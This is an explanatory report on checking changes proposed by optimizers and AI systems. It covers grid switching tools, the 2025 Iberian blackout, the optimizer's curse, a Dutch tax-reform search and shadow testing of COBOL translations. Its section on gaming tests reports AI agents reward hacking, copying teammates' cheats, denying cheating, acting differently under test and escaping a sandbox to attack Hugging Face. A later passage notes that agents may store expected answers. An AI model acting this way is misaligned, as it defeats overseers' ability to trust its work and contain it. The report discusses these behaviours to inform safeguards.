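The DC approximation's main limitation is that it leaves out voltage changes. It sets every voltage to its normal value and ignores reactive power, so it can't show that a switching action would push a substation 20 kilovolts (kV) over its limit.

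### Checking for the next failure

N-1 analysis repeats the power-flow calculation for each component on a list, with only that component removed. For example, the three lines each have a limit of 160 MW and together carry 300 MW.

| Lines in service | Load on each | Load on each after one more trips | N-1 secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 MW | 150 MW | Yes |
| 2 | 150 MW | 300 MW | No |

Suppose a tool proposes opening one line, perhaps for maintenance. The other two would carry 150 MW each, which is under the limit, so the change would pass a check that assumed no further failures. But if one of those two then tripped, the last line would carry 300 MW, nearly twice its limit. Protective equipment would disconnect it, and the city would lose its supply. Opening one of the three lines therefore halves the power the grid can deliver while staying N-1 secure, from 320 MW to 160 MW.

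The DC approximation works well for this example because the lines are identical and we only need to know how much active power each one carries.

### The seconds after a fault

An N-1 check normally describes the grid after it has settled. Dynamic simulation covers the seconds before that, in steps of a few milliseconds. For each conventional generator it tracks the balance

M × (rate of change of speed) = mechanical power in − electrical power out

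where M measures the inertia of the spinning parts. If a short circuit stops power from leaving a power station for a tenth of a second, steam keeps driving the turbine and the generator speeds up. The simulation shows whether it swings back into step with the rest of the grid or pulls away, in which case protective equipment would disconnect it.

Generators in different regions can also swing against each other for minutes. The damping ratio describes how fast such an oscillation fades. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, gives a ratio above 5% as good practice. Each swing is about 27% smaller than the last at a ratio of 5%, but only about 6% smaller at 1%.

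These simulations need data on how thousands of devices respond, including solar inverters that the grid operator doesn't own. EPRI describes two blackouts in which the data were missing or wrong. In Brazil in 2023, the operator didn't know the risk it was running because models of wind and solar equipment were inaccurate. One line tripped, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power. In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a dip in voltage made rooftop solar inverters disconnect across the country. The grid's owner went door to door collecting logs from thousands of inverters to find out why, and engineers used the logs to improve their models.

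### Tools that propose switching

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output. Congestion measures cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*. Changing switch settings inside a substation is much cheaper. A substation's lines meet at conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins two busbars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two electrically, which changes the routes power takes. Operators have made little use of this. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, explain that the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the grid and that most are unusable.

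*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool that the Dutch operator TenneT built to search these arrangements. That version covered nine substations in one part of the 110 kV grid and planned each day's switching the evening before. The tool uses DC power flow to test every arrangement with up to three open couplers, both with all equipment working and under N-1. It then combines the good arrangements into plans for the whole day and picks 20 to 30 that differ from each other. Finally, it tests those plans with AC power flow, again including N-1, using the same commercial software that TenneT's operators use.

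Simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step. The 10–20% range is a first impression from using the tool, as Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis over many congested days to a later article. The reductions are also calculated from forecasts, and they list checking plans against real-time data as a future improvement.

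Their account of how operators used the tool is more informative for vetting. Computing new plans every evening took too long and gave operators too many unfamiliar plans to understand before using one. TenneT therefore deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist of plans. The tool runs the AC checks on these plans each day, and developers revise the list less often, for example monthly, after going through new plans with operators. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observing TenneT's control room, reports that the tool still gives advice in one direction only and that operators have to piece together information from many separate systems.

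#### Two optimizers from 2026

Groeneveld and colleagues, who include TenneT staff, used data from one very congested day on the Dutch grid. Without switching, the worst N-1 loading was above 100% in almost every hour and peaked at 144%. Their program searched 252,094 arrangements and found all the plans with the best trade-offs between line loading and the amount of switching. One plan kept the worst loading to about 80%. An evolutionary algorithm, a typical faster method that improves plans through random changes, found no plan under 100% in 30 minutes on the same problem. A safe plan may therefore exist even when a tool of that kind finds none.

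The 80% figure comes from DC power flow alone. Groeneveld and colleagues state that a result under 100% does not establish that the plan works in AC power flow, or that voltage, dynamic stability and protective equipment would be acceptable.

Westerbeck and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much difference an AC check makes. Two of them work for Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany. Their optimizer also searches with DC power flow. In three minutes, it tried 768,064 arrangements of one European operator's grid, each against 752 possible outages. It then runs a full AC N-1 check on the most promising candidates. On a second operator's grid, only 16.9% of these candidates passed. About a quarter failed because overloads that had improved in the DC calculation did not improve in the AC one, or because more lines became critical. For many others, the AC calculation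 never balanced, and the researchers suspect that voltage collapse was a major reason.

The optimizer sends on only arrangements that look good in the DC calculation, which favors those the calculation overrates, so the 83% rejection rate is not DC power flow's error rate across all arrangements. With the surviving candidates, the total N-1 overload still fell from 1,269 MW to 160 MW on the first grid and from 2,637 MW to 905 MW on the second. On the second grid, a simpler plan with no split substations reached 918 MW. The researchers expect operators to prefer it, because the 13 MW difference is barely larger than a typical forecast error and every extra switching action adds risk.

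On the first grid, no single action helped, and the simplest successful plans combined two or three. Some actions make matters worse unless they are combined with others, so a reviewer can't safely approve only part of such a plan. Someone also has to check the grid's state between switching actions.

| Tool described by | Search | Second check | Outside the automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viebahn and colleagues | DC, including N-1 | AC, including N-1 | Dynamic stability; voltage is not an objective |
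| Groeneveld and colleagues | DC N-1 | None | Voltage, dynamic stability, protection |
| Westerbeck and colleagues | DC N-1 | AC N-1 | Short circuits, dynamic stability |

Operators have to do the remaining checks themselves, and they have little time. Westerbeck and colleagues say operators have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions in Germany and under 30 in Belgium, so their tool aims to finish in 15. Tools from a German research project, *InnOpTEM*, showed potential to reduce payments to power stations, but with these tools too, operators would still need to check extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage grids.

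One remedy is to do the slow studies in advance. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) looked for a few arrangements that work well in many conditions, so that engineers could study short circuits and dynamics for each one beforehand. On a standard 118-node test grid, using a model that includes voltage, choosing among four arrangements for a pair of substations cut generation costs by at most 0.147%. The gain is modest, but four arrangements are few enough for people to know well, much like TenneT's shortlist.

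Another approach is to ask operators what the models leave out. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed arrangements and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules that a program can apply. This works for objections that experienced people can put into words, and it leads the optimizer to propose fewer bad plans next time.

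### Language-model assistants

Language models have had a more clerical role so far. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of the NREL assistant that tests its suggestions on a digital twin. The assistant is also meant to search operating procedures, which could save time, since the North American reliability standards ran to 1,926 pages.

The preliminary test was much narrower and didn't check whether the assistant recommends good actions. Grid companies keep one model for real-time operation and another for planning, and the two can use different names for the same equipment. The researchers had a language model match the names. They then simulated a disturbance in both the converted model and one built from the control room's state estimate, and the power flows and frequency matched closely. This is useful because engineers need to match the models before they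 can run today's conditions through a planning study.

The California operator's pilot covers maintenance requests, which list equipment that will be out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a plan for the tool to check each new request for anomalies, identify the transmission paths it affects and suggest next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. Planners use the requests in studies of future grid conditions, so an error in a request can lead them to simulate the wrong grid configuration. The results reported since then cover only the tool's speed, but the operator could measure its accuracy by planting known errors in old requests and counting how many it flags.

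### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, presents the findings of a 49-member panel that investigated. The blackout shows in detail what can happen when people make many quick changes to a live grid, although operators did the switching by hand and the panel's tree of root causes contains no AI system.

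The collapse began with high voltage. Spain controlled voltage mainly with conventional power stations, which can adjust how much reactive power they absorb, and with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power when operators connect them. Wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power. For example, a solar farm that absorbed 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar if its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. The Spanish operator had identified this weakness and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

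Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kV, so a voltage within the permitted range could be almost high enough to disconnect them.

#### The morning of 28 April

There had been warnings. EPRI notes that voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes on 22 April and fell just as fast on 24 April. On the night of 27 April, one of the two generators assigned to control voltage there became unavailable, and the operator did not replace it. Spain began the next day with fewer large voltage-controlling generators than on any other day of 2025.

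Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly on shunt reactors and lines. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link to France.

Two oscillations followed shortly after noon. Operators in Spain and France responded under an agreed protocol by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures raise voltage because they reduce the reactive power that lines absorb. An energized line produces reactive power but also absorbs an amount that rises with the square of its load. In the three-line example, two lines carrying 150 MW each absorb an amount proportional to 2 × 150² = 45,000, while three lines carrying 100 MW each absorb only 3 × 100² = 30,000. Reconnecting the third line therefore cuts absorption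 by a third, and that line also produces reactive power. Reducing exports lowers the load on the lines, so they also absorb less.

The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to support the voltage. At 12:32, the oscillations had faded, the voltage was below 420 kV, and about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

| Time | Event |
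|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly within Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
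| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, fails |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next plant to disconnect. Operators had more reactors available but not enough time to connect them by hand. Automatic systems designed to respond to falling frequency then cut off customers as intended, but EPRI thinks they may have made the overvoltage worse.

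After the cascade, the panel used simulation to test explanations for it. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented it. The simulations showed that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would still have lost synchronization even with much more inertia from heavy spinning generators. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia.

#### A disagreement about the damping measures

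ENTSO-E judges that the measures succeeded in damping the oscillations. EPRI, which estimated damping ratios of 1% or less during four oscillations that day, calls them relatively ineffective. They differ partly because they measured different things. A low ratio during an oscillation shows that the grid was fragile at that moment, and the repeated oscillations suggest that it stayed fragile. But the last two oscillations died away after operators acted.

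Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, funded EPRI's review and supplied some of its data. They own power stations, and the panel found that some conventional power stations had not provided the voltage support the rules required. The companies therefore have an interest in how much attention falls on the grid operator. The review also predates the final report and relies on ENTSO-E's factual report from October 2025. Its count of switching actions is more reliable than its judgments about what operators should have done, because the list of actions comes from that factual report.

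EPRI also argues that starting hydroelectric generators fitted with stabilizers would generally damp such oscillations better than reconnecting lines, and could have helped control voltage too. The reports it reviewed do not explain why operators didn't do this.

### Stale models and side effects

A study made the day before assumes that a particular set of generators and lines will be in service. Its conclusions may no longer hold if a generator goes offline overnight or operators reconnect lines that the study modeled as disconnected. EPRI could not tell from the investigation reports which combinations of lines Spain's planners had studied for 28 April.

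Models can also go out of date in minutes. Control rooms typically rerun their N-1 and stability checks every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The ten-minute burst of switching on 28 April contained 24 changes, or one every 25 seconds. At that rate, a check that runs every five minutes would be about twelve changes behind just before its next run. EPRI warns that operators can then put a grid into a high-risk state without knowing it. The public reports don't list the Spanish control room's tools or their results, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened there.

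Software that proposes switching actions would worsen this problem if operators accepted its proposals faster than they could update the model. Each accepted action also changes the grid on which the remaining proposals were tested.

The damping measures raise a separate concern that fresh data wouldn't remove. They were meant to control oscillations, but they had a harmful side effect. UKERC concludes that operators should check established procedures for unintended consequences as the grid changes. An optimizer scored only on line loading would also ignore its effects on everything else. If it also relies on DC power flow, it can't calculate the effect on voltage. An AC check would catch a steady rise in voltage if someone had set a voltage limit for it to enforce, with enough margin below the level at which generators disconnect.

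Even a full AC check would have missed part of what happened in Spain. The panel found that protective equipment at some plants disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A model built from the rules would have shown those plants still running. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see or control most of them. The panel recommended that operators verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, which would correct the models as well as the equipment.

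To deal with the timing problem, operators commonly wait between switching actions to see what each one does, according to EPRI. If they wait for a new analysis each time and the analysis software runs every five minutes, they can make at most twelve changes an hour, however many an AI system proposes.

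## Why changes found by automated search do better in simulation than in use

A grid operator who waits for a new analysis after every switching action must still decide how much to trust it. If software chose the next action because it had the best simulated result out of thousands, the action will probably do worse in use than it did in simulation. This happens even when the simulator is right on average and nobody has cheated or made a mistake.

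### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. For a simulated change, the estimate has two parts:

score = true value + error

Even if the simulator's error averages zero for each candidate, picking the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high. A candidate can come first because it is good or because its score overstates how good it is, and usually both contribute. A candidate picked at random would have an unbiased score.

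Suppose each candidate's error, meaning its score minus its true value, averages zero. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the one with the highest true value. W's score is at least as high as B's and its true value is no higher, so W's error is at least as large as B's. B is the best candidate regardless of the scores, so its error averages zero. W's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever put the wrong candidate first.

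The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate has a true value of zero and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of three scores then averages 0.85, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of a million about 4.9.

Real candidates differ in true value, and the expected disappointment shrinks as those differences grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this while correcting some of their original figures. The last two columns below assume that true values vary around zero as much as the errors do.

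| Candidates | Winner's score if all are worth zero | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Searching more widely is still worthwhile, because the top-scoring candidate out of a million has three times the true value of the top-scoring candidate out of ten. But the gap between score and true value also triples, which probably helps explain why 83% of one grid optimizer's candidates failed the AC check.

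### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which combine each score with what the analyst already knew about changes of that kind. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the correction is

corrected score = average + r × (score − average)

r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

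Suppose benefit reforms save 100 million a year on average, and true savings and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of 20 million. Then r is 400/800, or 0.5, and a reform that scores 160 million should be expected to save 130 million.

A score of 160 needs the same correction whether software tried ten reforms or a million, as long as r and the average are right, because the formula doesn't include the number of candidates. The correction can also change which reform ranks first. If the average is 100, a familiar reform that scores 150 with an r of 0.9 drops to 145, while an unusual one that scores 170 with an r of 0.5 drops to 135.

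An agency can estimate r by comparing its past forecasts with real outcomes, though few forecasters have made this comparison. If reforms it expected to save 10 million more than average actually saved 6 million more, r is about 0.6. Rerunning the simulation with different random draws is no substitute, because every run shares the same assumptions.

The formula fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. A programming fault that affects only rare cases can cause this. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 20 to its score, and true values and ordinary errors vary as in the table. A search of ten candidates will almost certainly miss the fault. A search of a million will include about 100 candidates that trigger it, and one of them will win with a score of about 23.5. The formula would estimate the winner's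 true value at about 11.8, but the average would be only 1.8.

Shrinking the scores toward their average doesn't correct systematic errors, which push many candidates' scores in the same direction. For example, a simulator that ignores tax avoidance overstates the revenue from every increase in the top tax rate, so the average is too high as well. A search using that simulator will also favor raising the top rate over other ways of raising money.

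### Searching the Dutch tax code

Many low- and middle-income households in the Netherlands lose more than 80 cents of each extra euro they earn, because several benefits and credits shrink at once. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka, 2026) describes TaxSolver, a program that searches for reforms to fix this. TaxSolver starts from a list of goals and works out tax rates, income cutoffs and benefit amounts that meet them, whereas an ordinary microsimulation scores a reform that someone has already written.

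It can do this because a tax bill is a simple sum. In one of their examples, a person earning €52,000 pays 10% on the first €25,000, 20% on the next €25,000 and 30% on the last €2,000, which comes to €8,100. If the three rates are unknowns a, b and c, then

tax = 25,000a + 25,000b + 2,000c

Every taxpayer has a formula like this, and each goal sets a limit on the results. Standard optimization software can then find the best rates within the limits, or prove that no rates meet every limit.

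The Dutch version covers 15 rules and 13,500 invented taxpayers, each representing 1,000 real ones. The researchers required that no household lose more than 5% of its net income and that total revenue stay within 1.5% of its current level. They also capped the share of an extra euro that anyone could lose, trying six caps from 55% to 80%. For each cap, the program found the reform that gave up the least revenue, then searched for the simplest set of rules that cost at most a further 1% of revenue.

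Nine rules were enough with a cap of 65%, and eight with a cap of 75%. Both reforms replaced several targeted benefits with a payment to everyone. Small losses for about 60% of households paid for large gains among the poorest tenth. Five of the six searches took minutes and the other took 38 minutes, while designing and testing a single reform usually takes weeks. The researchers also tried 92 combinations of limits and found that 21 were impossible. For example, with a cap of 55%, no reform could stay within the revenue limits and keep every household's loss to 4% or less. The program traced the conflict to 22 households.

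Verhagen and colleagues present these reforms as illustrations. They built their simulated taxpayers from published totals, most of which cover one characteristic at a time, so home ownership in the data is unrelated to having a partner. They also left out the mortgage-interest deduction for lack of public data. The Dutch finance ministry uses the method to assess reforms.

#### Behavior the search leaves out

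The Dutch searches hold everyone's income fixed. In a smaller example in the paper, with 1,000 taxpayers and a single tax schedule, the best reform raises 7.5% more revenue than the current schedule if incomes stay fixed, but 4.9% less if they respond to tax rates with an elasticity of 0.25. The guarantees to other taxpayers let the program change little except the top rate, and high earners' responses reduce the revenue that rate can raise.

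The researchers did not repeat this test on the Dutch reforms, so the next two examples are inferences from the schedules they published, not findings of the paper.

Couples could lower their tax by moving income from one partner to the other. The reform with the 75% cap taxes income at 21.7% between €10,000 and €35,000 and at 52.3% above that. It also gives the lower earner in a couple a credit of 8.3% on income between €20,000 and €50,000. A couple who run a company together and pay themselves €60,000 and €10,000 would owe €18,500 before benefits. If they changed their salaries to €36,000 and €34,000, they would owe about €10,000. Progressive tax codes often reward such arrangements, and other rules may limit them, but the search assumes that nobody makes them.

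Some parents might also work less under either reform. Both abolish the childcare allowance and pay households just over €8,900 a year for each child. In the search, a euro of childcare allowance is equivalent to a euro of cash. But parents get the present allowance only for childcare they pay for, whereas they could take the cash and look after their children themselves.

These omissions matter more because a search tends to stop right at a limit. In the Dutch reforms, the largest household losses are exactly 5%, so any cost the model leaves out would push those households over the limit. The guarantees also don't cover real households unlike any of the invented ones. To address this gap, Verhagen and colleagues suggest requiring the guarantees to hold across many plausible populations.

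### Gaming a test and recognizing one

TaxSolver is ordinary optimization software with no information about its reviewers. The optimizer's curse would arise even if a program drew tax rates at random and kept the best. An AI agent built on a language model can also work out how a check operates and pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The statistical correction doesn't help with reward hacking, because the error isn't random and can occur with a single proposal.

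The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports further results from the tracker in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
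| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. At an agency that received 5,000 proposals a year, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 40 proposals that involved cheating, and a rate of 8.0% would mean about 400. These rates may not apply to an agency, because the scenarios are not a sample of government work.

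Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An agency that runs many agents therefore has a reason to keep rejected proposals where other agents can't read them.

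The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

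A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, though it can suspect one without acting on the suspicion. If a model suspects a test almost every time, testers have few runs in which it doesn't to use for comparison, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Monitoring the model in use could partly make up for this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of models before release.

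A controller or other software designed by an AI could act differently during a test than in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that did this without AI, cutting their diesel cars' emissions during official tests. A tax schedule or a list of switching actions has the same effects whether or not anyone is testing it, so reviewers can reduce the problem by asking for a fixed proposal that they can read in full.

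### Second simulators and withheld scenarios

One remedy for the optimizer's curse is to search with one simulator and score the winner with another. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the winner's luck in the first doesn't carry over to the second. When a million candidates are all worth zero, the winner averages 4.9 in the first simulator and 0 in the second. The agency shouldn't send a hundred finalists to the second simulator and pick the best, because that is another search, and the new winner's second score would be about 2.5 too high.

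In practice the two simulators' errors are often related. With a correlation of 0.6, the winner's second score would still be about 2.9 too high (0.6 times 4.9). Two tax models may rely on the same household survey, and two grid models may rely on the same equipment records. Separate teams also make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. Over a million test cases, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. If one language model writes both simulators, they may share even more mistakes.

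An agency can also withhold some scenarios from the proposer, such as a tenth of the household records or a set of winter evenings on the grid, and test proposals on them. This catches proposals that work well only on the cases used in the search. For the Dutch reforms, an analyst could generate another 13,500 taxpayers and count the households that lose more than 5%. But withheld scenarios don't correct flaws in the simulator itself, such as the DC approximation ignoring voltage.

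Withheld scenarios also become less useful each time the agency uses them. If a proposer submits 50 harmful variants and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The agency can limit submissions, replace the scenarios regularly and tell the proposer only whether each variant passed.

Keeping tests secret also helps against deliberate gaming, because an agent can't tailor its work to a test it has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Withheld scenarios must also be kept on computers that the proposing agents can't reach. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

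### Staying close to past experience

Simulators are usually most reliable under conditions like those in their data, so an agency can restrict a search to changes that resemble past ones. TaxSolver does this to a small extent. It can keep or drop an existing complex rule, but it can rescale it by at most 10%. In both of the Dutch reforms above, it raised one child benefit by the full 10%.

It is hard to define how far a change is from past experience, because every part of a proposal can be familiar while the combination is new. Small steps also add up. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that a government could split a large reform into stages, with each stage becoming the starting point for the next. If each stage can cost a household 5% of its income, it could lose almost 10% after two stages and 23% after five. Measuring every stage against the original system would prevent this.

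Any such limit also excludes some good changes. The universal payment in the Dutch reforms has no equivalent in the current code, so a strict limit would have ruled it out.

### Proofs about a model

TaxSolver proves that its reforms meet the limits set for them, but only for the taxpayers in its data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs much more broadly. It calls for a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification.

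The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the programme's funding as open and describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), and how such tools would fit into society.

Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every case in the model, including rare ones that a sample would miss. A fairly small program can check each step, so reviewers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, and a persuasive explanation can't make a false step pass.

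A proof of safety shows only that a change is safe if the model is accurate, and no step of the proof checks the model's accuracy. Before the Iberian blackout, for example, an engineer could have written a valid proof that assumed every Spanish plant followed the voltage rules. Some plants didn't, so the proof's conclusion about the real grid could have been false.

The risk that a model is wrong can easily exceed the risk allowed by a proof that relies on it. Suppose a proof shows that a switching plan has a 0.1% chance of causing an overload if the model is right. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, in which case the plan would cause an overload one time in five. The total risk is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. Automated search can increase that part of the risk, because some plans will be provable only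 because of the model's mistakes, and a search for plans that score well on the model will tend to find them.

Modelers can build some of their uncertainty into the model, for example by requiring a tax guarantee to hold for every elasticity from 0 to 0.5. The guarantee would then be more likely to hold in reality, but fewer reforms would pass, and none might pass if the model covered every possibility. The specification can also be wrong. The Dutch limit would let every household in the country lose 4.9% of its income if the revenue limits allowed it, which a parliament probably would not want.

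A proof requires someone to write down its assumptions, and reviewers can check some of them directly. If one assumption is that a certain power plant stays connected at voltages up to 435 kV, an engineer can test the plant's protective equipment.

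## Running the changed system alongside the old one

Shadow deployment runs the new version on real inputs beside the old one without letting the new version's results take effect, so reviewers can depend less on models. For old government software, this is often the closest thing available to a full test. It reveals much less about a power grid or a law, because each action there changes what happens next.

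### The procedure

Suppose a pension agency has used AI to translate its payment program from COBOL into Java. Engineers first send a copy of each new claim or report of a death to the new program, while the original goes to the old one as usual. Both programs also need the same starting records. If the new program reads a pensioner's file after the old one has posted that day's update, it may apply the update twice and produce a mismatch that the translation didn't cause.

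The engineers then block the new program's effects by giving it its own copy of the records to write to and replacing its links to banks, printers and other agencies with stand-ins that record what it sends. Some stand-ins also have to return a reply. If the new program requests someone's earnings from the tax agency, the stand-in can return the reply that the old program received that day. But if the new program makes a request that the old one never made, there is no reply to return, and the run can't show what would have happened.

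Next, a program compares the two sets of outputs. It has to ignore harmless differences, such as the time printed on a letter, but each exception can hide a fault. For example, an exception for differences under a dollar would hide a translation that drops the cents. The engineers also have to decide how often to reset the new program's records to match the old program's. If they reset them every night, they may miss errors that build up over months. If they never do, one wrong figure in January can cause a mismatch every month afterwards.

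Finally, people sort the mismatches by cause. If the programs disagree on 1,400 of 200,000 pensions, staff might find that 900 differ by exactly one dollar and another 450 belong to people born on the first of a month. That leaves 50 to examine one at a time.

Old government software suits this method because it processes many records in batches, and a payment calculated tonight has little effect on tomorrow's claims. Agencies also keep archives, so they can run the new program on last year's inputs and compare its results with what the old program paid, provided they can restore the records and benefit rates from that time.

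### What a mismatch means

When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*). For example, the old program might pay some widows $12 a month more than the new one does.

| Why the old program pays $12 more | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
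| The law requires it, and the translation lost the rule | Correct the new program |
| A court settlement in 1987 required it, and nobody updated the manual | Keep the payment and document the rule |
| A programmer made a mistake in 1987 | Get legal advice on future and past payments |

The old code may look the same in all three cases, with one line that adds 12 for a certain type of claim. Staff may have to search decades of statutes and memos to find out why that line is there. A language model can speed up the search, but reviewers should ask for the document that supports its answer.

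A match can mislead too. If the old program misapplies the law, a faithful translation does the same and the comparison finds nothing.

An AI agent told to eliminate mismatches may also cheat, for example by storing the expected answers for the cases it has seen. Vals AI guards against this in its benchmark with a separate checker that gives zero to any submission that copies in expected outputs or secretly runs the original program. An agency can also keep part of its archive from the agent and use it for the final comparison, as it would withhold scenarios from a simulator search.

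### How much a clean run establishes

Suppose the new program has the same small chance p of going wrong on each case. The chance that n independent cases all match is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent cases produce no mismatch, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

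| Cases without a mismatch | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong payments this allows in 70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 210 |
| 210 million | 1 in 70 million | 1 |

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays roughly 70 million people. Even if the old and new programs agreed on a million cases, the new one could still make up to about 210 wrong payments a month, or none. "Wrong" here means different from the old program's result, since the comparison has no other standard.

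The rule assumes the cases are independent and resemble the ones the program will process later. Twelve monthly payments to the same pensioner mostly run the same code, so they count for little more than one case. The count also restarts whenever someone changes the new program, because the earlier cases tested a different version. Ferenczi and colleagues found that a repair could break cases that had matched before, so they reran their whole collection.

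Calendar events that fall outside the shadow run are a bigger problem. A run from March to August doesn't test the yearly cost-of-living increase, which Social Security recipients first receive in January. The old and new programs could agree on 420 million payments over those six months, and the new one could still get every January payment wrong.

Short runs also miss rare cases. A rule that applies to one person in 500,000 affects 140 people out of 70 million. A random sample of a million would include two of them on average, but about 14% of such samples would include none. If the rule applies to one person in 10 million, about 90% of samples would miss it.

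The agency can replay several past Januaries from its archive. Engineers can also record which branches of the code the live inputs have used and invent cases for the rest. Invented cases also have weaknesses, which studies of AI translation have measured.

### Testing AI translations of COBOL

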